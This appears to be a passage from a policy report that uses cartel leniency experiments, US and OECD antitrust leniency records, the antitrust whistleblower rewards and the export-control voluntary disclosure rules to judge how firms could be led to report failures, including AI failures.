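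Letting cartel members report without a discount on their fine made cartels more stable, because members could threaten to punish each other by reporting. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Their later paper, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011), found that the share of subjects trying to form a cartel also fell, from 59% to 32%.

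Leniency also made cartels harder to re-form. With fines alone, members immediately re-formed close to 40% of convicted cartels. With leniency, they rarely did so after one member had cheated and reported the other. Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment showed no such reduction. Bigoni and colleagues think this is because subjects in that experiment could not report before the others saw their prices, and a secret report destroys more trust than a conviction that follows the authority's own investigation.

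### Prices and rewards

In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, fewer pairs colluded when cartels were banned, but those that did charged more. The average price was higher under the fine alone than with no ban, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Leniency brought the average back down to about the level with no ban.

One reason is that fewer weak cartels formed. With no ban, 27% of subjects starting a cartel chose a price of 4 or less, which suggests that they had talked only to trick their partner. This share fell to about 16% under the fine and 17% under leniency. Subjects who joined cartels were also less likely to cheat. Under leniency, those who cheated after at least one round of collusion averaged 119 points a round afterwards, compared with 160 under the fine alone, so they had reason to expect cheating to lower their earnings.

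The cartel price of 7.0 under leniency partly reflects how the experiment counted cartels. It no longer counted a cartel once someone had reported it, so the price war that followed did not lower the average. In rounds when partners talked for the first time, cartel prices averaged 6.7 under leniency and 7.0 under the fine alone. Both were above the average of 5.9 with no ban.

Hinloopen and Soetevent found that leniency lowered prices. Groups charged more than the competitive price in 16% of rounds under leniency, compared with 50% under the fine alone. At least one member undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels, and no cartel survived for more than one round. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that these subjects, who never changed partners, could not recover from an early betrayal, whereas subjects in their own experiment could learn from a price war and be more loyal to the next partner.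 Firms in a small industry usually keep the same rivals, as in Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show which difference mattered.

Both games may also make talking more important than it is in real markets. *From overt to tacit collusion* (2008) objects that in earlier repeated games, subjects could avoid the competitive outcome only through illegal price talks. Real firms can sometimes keep prices high by watching each other. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, prices outside cartels averaged 4.2 under the fine and 4.1 under leniency, compared with 3.5 with no ban. This may mean that some pairs who avoided talking colluded silently.

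Rewards produced the lowest prices, even though more subjects tried to form cartels than under leniency. Many subjects wanted to lure a partner into a cartel and collect the reward for reporting it. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round and another in the second. The remaining pair never reported theirs in the seven rounds they had left. Partners could have avoided any net loss by taking turns to report each other, but none did. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten also found more cartels with rewards than with fines alone. An authority that counted only the cartels it uncovered would see many more cases under rewards, but wouldn't know that most of them had barely raised prices.

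### Fines, detection odds and distrust

To separate the effects of the fine and the chance of detection, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* compared a 200-point fine at a 10% chance of detection with a 1,000-point fine at a 2% chance. Both give an expected fine of 20 points a round. Another version kept the 1,000-point fine but set the authority's chance of detection to zero, so members paid only if one of them reported. The paper uses data from 256 students in Rome.

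Its theory asks how confident a member must be in its partner before a cartel is worth joining. The minimum is

a / (a + b)

where a is what a member gains by cheating if its partner also cheats, and b is what it gains by staying loyal if its partner is loyal.

This example assumes a fine of 1,000 points, no chance of detection by the authority, and a cheat who charges 7 instead of the agreed 9. Under leniency, the cheat also reports. A loyal member with a cheating partner earns 20 points and pays the full fine, for a loss of 980. If it had also cheated and reported, it would have earned 171 and paid half the fine, for a loss of 329. The difference, a, is 651. If both members stay loyal, each expects 1,200 points over the life of the partnership. A member who cheats once and competes from then on expects about 863, so the gain from mutual loyalty, b, is 337. The minimum confidence is a /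 (a + b), which is 651 / 988, or 66%.

Without leniency, a member who cheats has no reason to report, so the risk of a fine is the same for cheating as for staying loyal, and the minimum is 31% whatever the size of the fine. The table compares the minimum under leniency with the share of subjects who tried to form a cartel. These shares are calculated from the 59% above and the differences between versions that the paper reports.

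| Fine and chance of detection | Minimum confidence under leniency | Tried to form a cartel, fine alone | Tried to form a cartel, leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points, 10% | 50% | 59% | 34% |
| 1,000 points, 2% | 75% | 38% | 25% |
| 1,000 points, zero | 66% | 54% | 28% |

Subjects feared each other more than they feared the authority. Under leniency, fewer of them tried to form a cartel when the game required more trust in a partner. Even when the authority had no chance of detecting a cartel, leniency combined with a high fine reduced attempts by nearly 50 percentage points compared with no ban.

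Raising the authority's own chance of detecting a cartel from zero to 2% reduced attempts to form one by 16 points under the fine alone, but by only 3 points under leniency, which was not statistically significant. However, a cartel formed only if both subjects agreed, and the share of pairs that did so under leniency fell significantly, from 9.1% to 4%, so inspections may still help under leniency.

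The high fine also deterred some subjects when there was no leniency and the authority could not detect cartels. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that it had an effect to call cartels illegal in the instructions, which the version with no ban did not do. The fine was also a real risk, because victims of cheating reported their partner in one case out of eight, even though they had to pay 1,000 points themselves.

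### From student cartels to real firms

A firm that has caused a failure alone has no partner who might betray it, so the finding that a high fine works without inspections does not apply to it. The effect of detection when there is only a fine is more relevant, but it concerns whether subjects break the rule. None of these games tests whether a lone violator would confess.

The games also cannot test whether a penalty for not reporting makes firms search less for violations, because no subject had to pay to discover a violation or could avoid looking for one.

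In these cartel experiments, the only time pressure was the risk that a partner would report first. In the experiments by Bigoni and colleagues, a member could report a cartel from an earlier round on the same terms as a new one, and the fine did not grow with the cartel's age. Hinloopen and Soetevent gave better terms to members who reported before their partners, but added no penalty for waiting several rounds. Neither design tested a reporting deadline or a daily late charge.

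The size of the leniency effect also depended on who took part. Bigoni and colleagues found that, in the first round with a new partner, 71% of subjects in Rome tried to form a cartel under the fine alone and 22% did under leniency. In Stockholm, the figures were 66% and 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because students in two European cities differed this much in the same game, the results are a poor basis for predicting how many managers would confess. The later experiment on fines and detection odds used only students in Rome.

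Students also played for small sums. The fines were 200 points (€1) and 1,000 points (€5), in sessions that paid about €24 on average. The ratio of the fine to the gain from collusion probably matters more than the amount in euros. The smaller fine was 2.5 times the extra profit from one round of full collusion, and the larger one was 12.5 times. But a manager may also fear prison, lawsuits or losing a job, which these games don't include.

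Subjects also knew the exact chance of detection, which never changed. Hinloopen and Soetevent chose 15% because an earlier study had estimated that authorities detect 13–17% of existing price-fixing cartels each year. A real firm has to guess its chance of detection, and its guess may change when a competitor is caught or an agency loses staff. The games show how people respond to known odds, but an authority also has to convince firms that the odds are real.

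In most of these experiments, subjects also had only 30 seconds or a minute to exchange acceptable prices, and could not make promises, threaten each other or explain a mistake. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, let subjects talk freely and found that leniency had little effect. Real conspirators can also talk freely, so distrust may break up fewer cartels outside the laboratory than the restricted experiments suggest.

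## Antitrust leniency: what the records show

Outside the laboratory, a cartel stays hidden until a member reports it or an authority finds it. To learn whether leniency works on real firms, researchers have to infer the number of hidden cartels from those that come to light. They have many programmes to study, since 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in the database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have one (*A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*).

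### How an application works

The Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, the part of its manual on criminal antitrust cases, sets out the US procedure. Suppose a lawyer for a concrete supplier finds emails in which a sales manager agreed on prices with two rivals. The lawyer asks the department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes cartels, for a marker. To get one, they must say that the company has found some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation, describe the conduct in general terms and name the company. They must also identify the product precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available.

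While the company holds the marker, neither rival can get one for the same cartel, so it has time to interview staff and collect documents. The marker can lapse, but the manual sets no standard number of days. Once the company provides enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any prosecutions have ended.

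The terms depend on what the Division already knows. Type A leniency is for a company that reports before the Division has opened an investigation or heard of the cartel from anyone else. It also protects current directors, officers and employees from prosecution if they cooperate. Type B leniency is for a company that misses those conditions but is the first to qualify. The Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict the applicant, and must consider leniency fair to the other cartel members. It decides case by case whether to protect the applicant's staff.

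Both types require the company to report the cartel promptly after discovering it, confess as a company, cooperate throughout and do its best to compensate victims. A company that forced others to join the cartel, or clearly led or started it, cannot qualify.

Leniency does not stop customers from suing. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, explains that applicants may even be the easiest targets, because they have little interest in appealing the authority's decision and it therefore becomes final against them first. A US law of 2004 therefore limits a successful applicant's liability to the actual damage instead of three times that amount. In the European Union, an immune applicant normally compensates only its own direct and indirect customers, and pays the other cartel members' customers only if those members cannot. EU law also stops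 courts from ordering the release of leniency statements to people who sue.

These limits can determine whether reporting saves a firm money. Suppose a US cartel member had $20 million in affected sales and overcharged its customers by 10%, or $2 million. *Department Of Justice Launches Program To Reward Antitrust Whistleblowers* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner, puts typical antitrust fines at 20–40% of affected sales, so the fine might be $6 million. If the authority catches the firm and its customers sue, the firm pays the fine and triple damages, $12 million in total. If the firm reports and they sue, it pays $2 million. Reporting is then cheaper if the chance of detection is above about 17%. Without the limit on damages, reporting would cost $6 million, and the chance would have to be above 50%.

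### From the 1978 programme to the 1993 reform

Under its original 1978 leniency programme, the Antitrust Division received about one application a year, and none led it to an international or large domestic cartel. In August 1993, it made leniency automatic for a qualifying company that reported before the Division had heard about the cartel from any other source. It also opened leniency to some companies that came forward later, and guaranteed protection to officers, directors and employees who came forward with the company. The Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, the text of the 1993 reform, states that leniency "will be granted" to a company that reports before an investigation has begun if it meets six conditions.

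Automatic immunity lets a firm know before it confesses that it won't be fined. If the fine were $10 million and a silent firm had a 20% chance of being caught, staying silent would cost it $2 million on average. Confessing with only an even chance of immunity would cost $5 million on average, so the firm would do better to stay silent. With automatic immunity, confessing would cost it nothing in fines.

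According to figures from Hammond (2010) that Lapenta cites, the application rate rose twenty-fold after the reform. But the Division changed several rules at once, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. Lapenta also notes that US criminal enforcement was becoming tougher at the time, which would have made immunity more valuable even under the old rules.

Tougher penalties have not had the same effect everywhere. Australia introduced prison sentences for cartel offences in 2009, and over the next four years its competition authority received fewer leniency applications. Lapenta considers it more likely that the threat of prison made existing cartels more stable, at least in the short term, than that it deterred cartels. Members with more to lose may watch each other more closely and punish betrayal more harshly. Lawyers in a British study also worried that the criminal offence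 was discouraging applications.

### Inferring the number of hidden cartels

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) covers every US cartel indictment and information report (another kind of formal charge) over 20 years. Miller modeled how the number of cartel discoveries should change if leniency makes cartels easier to detect or deters firms from forming them, then compared the predictions with the record. Discoveries jumped immediately after the 1993 reform, and this result held when he controlled for the business cycle, the Antitrust Division's budget and the fines it imposed. According to Lapenta, discoveries then fell quickly to their earlier level. Miller took this fall as consistent with deterrence.

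The initial jump in cartel discoveries after a leniency programme begins is easier to interpret than the later fall. If an authority uncovers 10% of 200 active cartels each year, it finds 20, and the total stays at 200 if 20 new ones form annually. If leniency doubles the detection rate, the authority uncovers 40 in the first year. Discoveries then fall as the number of active cartels shrinks. If 20 new cartels still form each year, the number of active cartels settles at 100 and discoveries return to 20 a year. Cartels now last half as long on average, which is a gain, but the programme has not deterred anyone from starting one. If deterrence cuts the number of new cartels to 10 a year, discoveries eventually settle at 10.

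A return to the old level could therefore come from clearing a backlog, while a lasting fall below it is better evidence of deterrence. Even a lasting fall is good evidence only if the detection rate stayed high, because if the authority became worse at finding cartels, discoveries could fall while the number of cartels grew. Miller's conclusion about deterrence is therefore less certain than his conclusion about detection. Lapenta also points out that the method assumes the cartels the authority discovers resemble the ones it doesn't.

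Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, examined EU cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the 1996 leniency programme had made collusion harder. One sign of success would have been a temporary rise in the average duration of detected cartels, because a new policy that breaks up the most fragile cartels leaves the more durable ones for the authority to find. Brenner found no such rise.

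Miller's and Brenner's findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two programmes differed. The European Commission revised its programme in 2002 to promise complete immunity to the first cartel member to inform, but Brenner's data end too soon after that to test the change. His result may reflect the weaker offer before 2002 more than the effect of leniency in general.

In Harrington and Chang's (2015) model, which Lapenta also describes, leniency reduces the number of cartels if the authority keeps up its other enforcement. If leniency applications draw staff away from the authority's own searches, the number of cartels can rise or fall. In that case, a cartel that expects none of its members to report it has less to fear than before the programme began.

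### Why applications fell after 2015

Between 2015 and 2021, leniency applications fell by 58% in OECD jurisdictions and by 65% across the 51 jurisdictions with complete data. Applications then recovered, reaching 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). The latest OECD figures show a 20% fall in 2024.

The table turns the OECD's yearly growth rates into an index, with 2015 as 100. It also shows dawn raids, which are authorities' unannounced inspections of companies' premises. Both series leave out the United States.

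| Year | Leniency applications | Dawn raids in cartel cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 100 |
| 2016 | 83 | 98 |
| 2017 | 75 | 111 |
| 2018 | 78 | 113 |
| 2019 | 67 | 117 |
| 2020 | 36 | 42 |
| 2021 | 41 | 89 |
| 2022 | 50 | 83 |
| 2023 | 79 | 72 |
| 2024 | 63 | 71 |

These totals count applications, including those from firms that applied after another member of the same cartel. A cartel that operated in ten countries may produce applications in each, so the total can fall by dozens if no member of one large international cartel applies.

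#### Damages claims

Many lawyers blame the decline in leniency applications on private lawsuits, especially after a 2014 EU directive made it easier for victims of cartels to claim damages. The timing supports this only partly. Lapenta studied nine EU countries that received many applications and had recently introduced such rules. Applications declined in most of them afterwards, but in some the decline had started earlier, and in others applications later rose again. The United States had a similar decline without any recent change to its rules on private claims. Private lawsuits also make the recovery in 2022 and 2023 hard to explain, since firms could still face them.

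In an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021), cartels became more stable when subjects could face damages claims. Leniency applications also fell notably, but that difference was not statistically significant. Most research considers only claims that follow an authority's decision, but victims can also sue before the authority decides, which raises the chance that someone exposes the cartel. Lai (2021) modelled both kinds of claim and found that lawsuits need not reduce applications if the law encourages claims against members that did not seek leniency. Damages probably discouraged some applicants, but they cannot explain the whole decline in applications.

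#### The cost of applying

An applicant may have to reconstruct meetings from years earlier, trace former employees and hire lawyers in several countries. In a 2014 French survey, 22% of lawyers and 10% of businesses complained about the administrative burden and cost. A survey conducted from December 2019 to March 2020 asked why immunity applications had declined over the previous five years. Only 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators named the burden of applying and cooperating as the main reason.

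Applying for leniency is also harder when a cartel spans several countries because, as the law firm Linklaters points out, no single place takes applications for all of them. Ten more jurisdictions in the OECD's database introduced programmes over the decade, so a global cartel now has more authorities to deal with. A firm that applies in one country but not another also risks revealing its involvement to the second country's authority. No study that Lapenta cites measures how many applications this problem prevents.

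#### Weaker detection

A firm has less reason to confess if it thinks the authority cannot find the cartel by itself. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped many inspections, raids fell by 64% and leniency applications fell by 46%. But between 2015 and 2019 applications fell by about a third while raids increased, and in 2023 applications rose by 58% while raids fell by 13%. A shortage of raids therefore explains the 2020 drop better than it explains the changes in the other years.

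Raids are an imperfect measure of what an authority can find alone, because many follow a leniency application. Ysewyn and Kahmann (2018) found that all but two of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 resulted from immunity applications. In Spain, leniency applications led directly to only 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022. A cartel could reasonably conclude from the Commission's record that it was safe as long as every member kept quiet. According to Linklaters, the Commission opened only six cartel investigations between 2020 and 2024.

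#### Fewer cartels

The hopeful explanation for the fall in applications is that leniency and large fines deterred firms from forming cartels. The OECD notes that several of the largest fines in antitrust history date from 2016 to 2018, shortly before applications reached their lowest point. Applications fell more steeply than cartel decisions, but decisions can come years after the applications that led to them, so the two need not fall together. Lapenta cites EU and US studies suggesting that the share of undetected cartels is high and has stayed fairly stable for decades, though the studies rest on strong assumptions.

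Lapenta also plotted applications against the age of each programme. They tended to increase once a programme was 12 years old and to decline after 24. Firms may need time to trust a new programme, and authorities may later rely on it too much. But this pattern comes from comparing different countries over only seven years, so it doesn't show that any single programme follows the same path. Lapenta concludes that no single explanation is enough. The evidence is weakest for the idea that there were fewer cartels to report.

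### Do applicants hurry?

By one estimate, 80–90% of leniency applications to the US Justice Department arrived after it had already opened an investigation, even though the race for immunity gives firms a reason to apply early. Most of these firms were probably responding to a higher chance of detection as well as to each other. Gärtner and Zhou (2012) studied why applicants delay, and linked the delay to antitrust policy and to changes in the economy. A cartel can evidently last for years under a rule that rewards the first to confess, until some outside event makes its members stop trusting each other.

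The race also gives a company little reason to hurry if it believes that it alone has discovered the violation. The 1993 US policy required a company to end the illegal conduct promptly after discovering it, but not to report it immediately. A general counsel who found an old cartel could stop it, say nothing and apply for leniency later if an investigation seemed likely.

In April 2022, the Antitrust Division closed this option by requiring applicants to report violations promptly after discovering them. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* presented the change as part of an effort to make the programme more transparent and predictable. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, was blunter, arguing that a company that "sits on its hands hoping it goes unnoticed" does not deserve leniency, according to an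 article on the legal site JD Supra.

Another article on JD Supra questioned whether the Division's new guidance might set a higher bar for applicants in some areas. A company that finds one suspicious email may need weeks to learn whether it is evidence of a crime. The Division may later decide that the company waited too long if it investigates first, but reporting right away could alert the Division to something harmless. The Department of Justice manual requires prompt reporting for both Type A and Type B leniency but doesn't specify a number of days.

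The marker solves part of this problem because a company needs only some evidence and a general description to get one, so it can report early and investigate afterwards. The promptness condition is harder on a company whose managers have already delayed. Suppose a new chief executive learns in June that the legal department found the cartel in January. If the Division considers five months too long, the company cannot get leniency by confessing, and the new chief executive has little reason to report what the old management hid. A penalty for late reporting can discourage confession in a similar way, but here the company loses the whole discount at once.

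It is unknown whether the condition has made companies report sooner or discouraged some from reporting at all. The OECD's yearly figures exclude US leniency applications, so the worldwide increase in 2022 and 2023 cannot be used to judge the US rule. A count of US applications would not settle the question without data on how long companies waited to report after discovering a violation.

A company that is buying another faces an earlier deadline. Under the manual, a buyer that finds a cartel in its target gets a presumption against prosecution only if the parties disclose the cartel before the deal closes, agree to pause the merger review or delay closing, and meet the other leniency conditions. This gives the buyer a reason to look for violations while it can still withdraw, but it doesn't help a buyer whose checks miss the cartel.

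### Paying employees to report first

On 8 July 2025, the Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service launched a reward programme for individuals who report antitrust crimes. A whistleblower can receive 15–30% of a fine or other recovery of at least $1 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner calculates that $20 million in affected sales could lead to a fine of $4–8 million and a reward of $600,000 to $2.4 million. The Postal Service pays the rewards, so the crime must affect the service, its revenues or its property. The firm warns that potential whistleblowers may not know whether a case qualifies.

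Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Offers New Incentives For Reporting Antitrust Violations* lists further limits on whistleblower rewards. The information must be new to the authorities, and the whistleblower must provide it voluntarily, before any formal legal demand. People who led or started the scheme cannot receive a reward, and neither can most people who learned of it through confidential legal advice.

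Under these conditions, employees compete with their own company to report first. If an employee reports first, the company can no longer get Type A leniency, because the Division has heard of the cartel from another source. If the company reports first, the employee's information is no longer new. A company that interviews 30 employees about a suspected cartel therefore alerts 30 potential claimants of a reward, which makes a long internal investigation riskier.

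The Division announced its first reward on 29 January 2026. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes a case against EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars. In November 2020, EBLOCK bought another auction platform whose staff were rigging bids with employees of a second company. The two groups shared confidential information about other buyers' bids, agreed on the most either company would offer, and used software to place fake bids in the names of real dealers. EBLOCK did not act immediately to stop the scheme, which continued until February 2022.

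EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors postpone a case while the company meets certain conditions. The whistleblower received $1 million, about 30% of the fine. A senior official in the Division said "the race is faster now" because employees and their lawyers could report to the Division before their company did.

The case shows that the Division was willing to pay a large reward within months of launching the programme, even for a scheme that had already ended. The effect on companies is less clear. Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports the Justice Department's claim of a "frenzy" of potential whistleblowers. That claim doesn't show how many reports are useful, or whether more companies have applied for leniency because they fear their own staff will report them.

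### What carries over to a firm acting alone

The company with the faulty hospital letters has no partner that might confess first, so the large increase in US leniency applications after 1993 is a poor guide to how it would respond to a similar offer. Its managers would still want to know the terms in advance, because confessing is risky for any firm when leniency is uncertain. But they could put off confessing for as long as they thought nobody would find out.

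If a firm has no rival that might report first, a promptness condition could supply some of the missing incentive, because the firm would lose its discount by waiting. But once it had waited too long, the leniency programme would give it no further reason to report. It would then need either a smaller discount for late reports or a penalty for silence, with a real chance of being detected.

The marker is useful even without a queue. Like the first notice in a staged report, it would let a firm report a failure as soon as it had some evidence of one. It would also preserve the firm's discount during the investigation.

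Protection from lawsuits would need a different design for AI failures. The EU rule mainly protects a leniency applicant from claims by other cartel members' customers, so it would not help a firm that caused all the harm itself. The American rule, which spares an applicant triple damages, would help only where the law otherwise allowed more than actual damages.

Employees are the closest thing such a firm has to accomplices. Rewarding employees who report could make managers worry that an engineer will report before they do, even if the regulator has few inspectors. But the American programme pays a share of the money recovered, and only for antitrust and related crimes. If a regulator used the same formula for accidents that broke no rule, there would be no fine to share, and the engineer would get no reward.

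## Export control: voluntary disclosure with a penalty for silence

A firm that exports goods without a licence usually has no accomplice who might confess first, but US export rules give it two other reasons to disclose the violation. Disclosure lowers the fine, and since 2023 a firm that finds a serious violation and chooses not to disclose it faces a higher one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules for commercial goods, software and technology, including dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

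The Export Administration Regulations still do not require anyone to report a violation, as *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements*, a briefing by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, notes. The enforcement chapter of those regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, does require anyone who has made a statement to the bureau (BIS), for example about who will use the goods, to correct it in writing immediately on learning that a material fact has changed. An exporter may therefore have to tell BIS things that reveal a violation.

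### Filing a disclosure

Suppose an audit on 1 March shows that a clerk misclassified a component and the company shipped $10 million worth of it to a restricted buyer without a licence. Under Section 764.5, the company should notify BIS as soon as possible. The first notice needs only the company's name, a contact and a brief description of the suspected violations. If BIS receives it on 10 March, the full account is due by 6 September, 180 days later. BIS recommends reviewing the past five years of exports. The account must explain when and how the violations occurred, who took part and what the goods were worth.

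A disclosure counts only if it arrives before any US agency has learned much the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. If a customs officer reports the shipments in May and BIS starts investigating, a company that gave its first notice in March still keeps its credit, because a full account delivered on time is treated as if it arrived on the date of that notice. The earlier date also applies to violations that the company found after March and did not mention in the notice. The notice works like an antitrust marker, except that it protects a date instead of a place in a queue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) introduced the 180-day limit for the full account by rule.

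A company that misses the September deadline commits no new violation, but it may lose some or all of its discount. It can get an extension if it applies before the deadline and shows that it began its review promptly. In return, BIS may require the company to agree to give the government more time to bring a case.

The rules set no fixed deadline for the first notice after discovery, whereas EPA allows 21 days. A company that delays mainly risks someone else telling the government first. The disclosure also needs senior management's full knowledge and authorisation, so an auditor who discovers a violation cannot secure credit for the company by emailing BIS on their own.

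Exporters can disclose minor or technical violations through a faster procedure. These violations, such as an immaterial error in an electronic filing, have no aggravating factors. The exporter sends a short account and may combine a quarter's violations in one submission. BIS generally closes the case within 60 days by taking no action or sending a warning letter. Aggravating factors include wilfulness, recklessness, concealment, a pattern of violations and the involvement of managers. If BIS suspects one, it can demand a full account within 180 days. An exporter that can't tell whether its violation is minor should use the slower procedure.

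### What disclosure does to the fine

BIS starts from a base penalty and adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating factors. The law caps the civil fine for one violation at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024), whichever is greater. In September 2024, BIS removed much lower caps for cases it did not consider egregious. The table applies the base amounts in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) to a single $10 million transaction.

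| Type of case | Maximum base penalty, disclosed | Maximum base penalty, not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, before September 2024 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Not egregious, since September 2024 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Egregious, since September 2024 | $10 million | $20 million |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the change in its new rule, *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). Under the old caps, a company that disclosed a $100 million transaction faced a base penalty of at most $125,000, which BIS thought was too little to deter violations or make companies invest in compliance.

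In every row of the table, disclosure halves the maximum. If a company expected to pay these amounts, the reporting inequality would favour disclosure only when the chance of detection was at least 50%. Removing the caps kept that threshold the same but increased the amounts. With a 20% chance of detection, disclosing the $10 million transaction used to cost $125,000, compared with an average of $50,000 for staying silent. Those figures are now $5 million and $2 million. Higher fines with a fixed percentage discount can therefore make a firm that is unlikely to be caught more reluctant to disclose, unless BIS also raises the cost of silence or usually charges disclosers much less than the base amount.

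### From a lost discount to a penalty for silence

Before April 2023, an exporter that found a serious violation and stayed silent lost the discount for disclosure but faced no added penalty for its silence. Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, changed this in a memo on 18 April 2023. The guidelines of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already contained a factor that could count for or against a company, but BIS had used it only to reward disclosure. From then on, BIS would also count it against a company that chose not to disclose a significant violation its compliance programme had uncovered. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, published a condensed version of the memo.

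The September 2024 rule turned this policy into regulation and made deliberate non-disclosure a separate aggravating factor. It also deleted a note saying that failure to disclose was not concealment. BIS argued that non-disclosure can increase the harm to national security, because the government loses the chance to limit that harm in ways a company could not. Under the new factor, BIS can bring charges over conduct that might otherwise have led to a warning letter.

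The law limits how much BIS can add to a fine for silence. For the $10 million transaction, BIS can raise a silent company's fine from $10 million to at most $20 million, which lowers the break-even chance of detection from 50% to 25%. In an egregious case, the base penalty for a silent company may already be the legal maximum, in which case BIS cannot increase it. But BIS can also deny a company the right to export, which could cost it more than any fine.

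The factor applies only if a company finds a significant apparent violation and chooses not to disclose it. It therefore adds to any reasons a company has for not looking for violations, although BIS can count a weak compliance programme against a company that never audits its exports.

General Prohibition 10 also gives a company a reason to disclose, even if it doesn't expect an inspection. Under this rule, nobody may sell, service, store or finance an item while knowing that someone exported it illegally. Suppose the exporter of the misclassified component says nothing and then supplies a replacement part for it in June. It has now committed a second violation, this time knowingly. Each further dealing can add another, although there is no daily penalty for staying silent. A company that discloses can ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with the goods. Vinson & Elkins write that exporters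 often overlook this problem until a later transaction forces them to face it, and that many companies routinely disclose even trivial violations to avoid it.

### Whether disclosures increased

BIS reported in its April 2023 memo that the number of disclosures had not materially changed. This statement covers roughly the ten months after June 2022, when BIS began resolving most minor cases within 60 days. It doesn't show the effect of treating silence as an aggravating factor, because BIS announced that policy in the same memo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations* likewise reports that the 60-day track sped up minor cases without changing the number of disclosures.

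In a January 2024 speech summarised by Gibson Dunn, Axelrod said BIS received nearly 80% more disclosures of potentially serious violations in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2022, while the total number of disclosures stayed about the same. BIS wanted this pattern, since the memo aimed to attract serious disclosures and not more minor ones. But the memo came out more than halfway through fiscal 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023.

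Other changes could have produced the same pattern. The United States had imposed strict controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, which gave companies more rules they could violate. The memo also let exporters combine minor violations in one filing, which lowers the count of minor disclosures even if exporters report as many mistakes as before. Suppose 100 of 500 disclosures were serious in the first year. An 80% rise would bring them to 180, and the total would stay at 500 only if minor disclosures fell from 400 to 320. Combined filings could account for some of that fall. BIS would need monthly counts of serious disclosures before and after April 2023, along with the dates on which exporters discovered the violations, to isolate the effect of the penalty for silence.

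Reports about other companies rose by 33%. BIS encourages these reports by promising that if a company's tip leads to enforcement, the company will get credit in any future case against it, even an unrelated one. A supplier or competitor can therefore gain by reporting an exporter, which creates a weak version of the race to report among cartel members.

### The arms rules: a duty for some destinations

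The State Department controls exports of weapons and other military items under separate regulations. Its voluntary disclosure procedure, 22 CFR 127.12, resembles the one at BIS but has a shorter deadline. According to training material from the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, exporters should notify the department immediately after discovering a violation and send a full disclosure within 60 calendar days if the first notice was incomplete.

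Disclosure is mandatory for certain embargoed destinations. Under 22 CFR 126.1(e)(2), anyone who knows or has reason to know of a prohibited sale or transfer to one of them must immediately inform the State Department. An arms maker that discovers two unlicensed shipments, one to an ally and one to an embargoed country, can choose whether to disclose the first but must report the second. "Reason to know" also covers a company that ignored obvious signs, whereas the aggravating factor at BIS applies only to a deliberate decision not to disclose.

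Comparing the State Department's disclosures about embargoed destinations with its disclosures about other destinations would be a better test of this duty than comparing its records with those of BIS. The two agencies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show what the duty achieves. According to Vinson & Elkins, BIS is conventionally seen as imposing many, arguably smaller, punishments, and the State Department as reaching fewer than five settlements a year. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, puts the maximum fine per violation at about $374,000 under the BIS rules and $1.2 million under the arms export law. A higher disclosure rate for arms could therefore come from the duty, the larger fines or the kind of company that makes weapons.

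A mandatory report can also prevent a company from earning credit for voluntary disclosure. BIS rules on foreign boycotts require companies to report certain requests they receive. If such a report reveals that the company broke the rules, BIS treats it as information from another source, so the company may lose the credit unless it has already disclosed the violation separately. Legislators who combine a reporting duty with a discount for voluntary disclosure need to decide whether one report can both satisfy the duty and earn the discount.

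### What companies have paid

Fines on companies that disclosed vary widely as a share of the goods' value. The first three cases in the table come from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The fourth comes from another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), which reports that BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch half the value of its exports to the Chinese company Huawei.

| Company that disclosed | Year of penalty | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
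|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | 2024 | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte | 2026 | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Bosch | 2026 | About $72 million | About $36 million | 50% |

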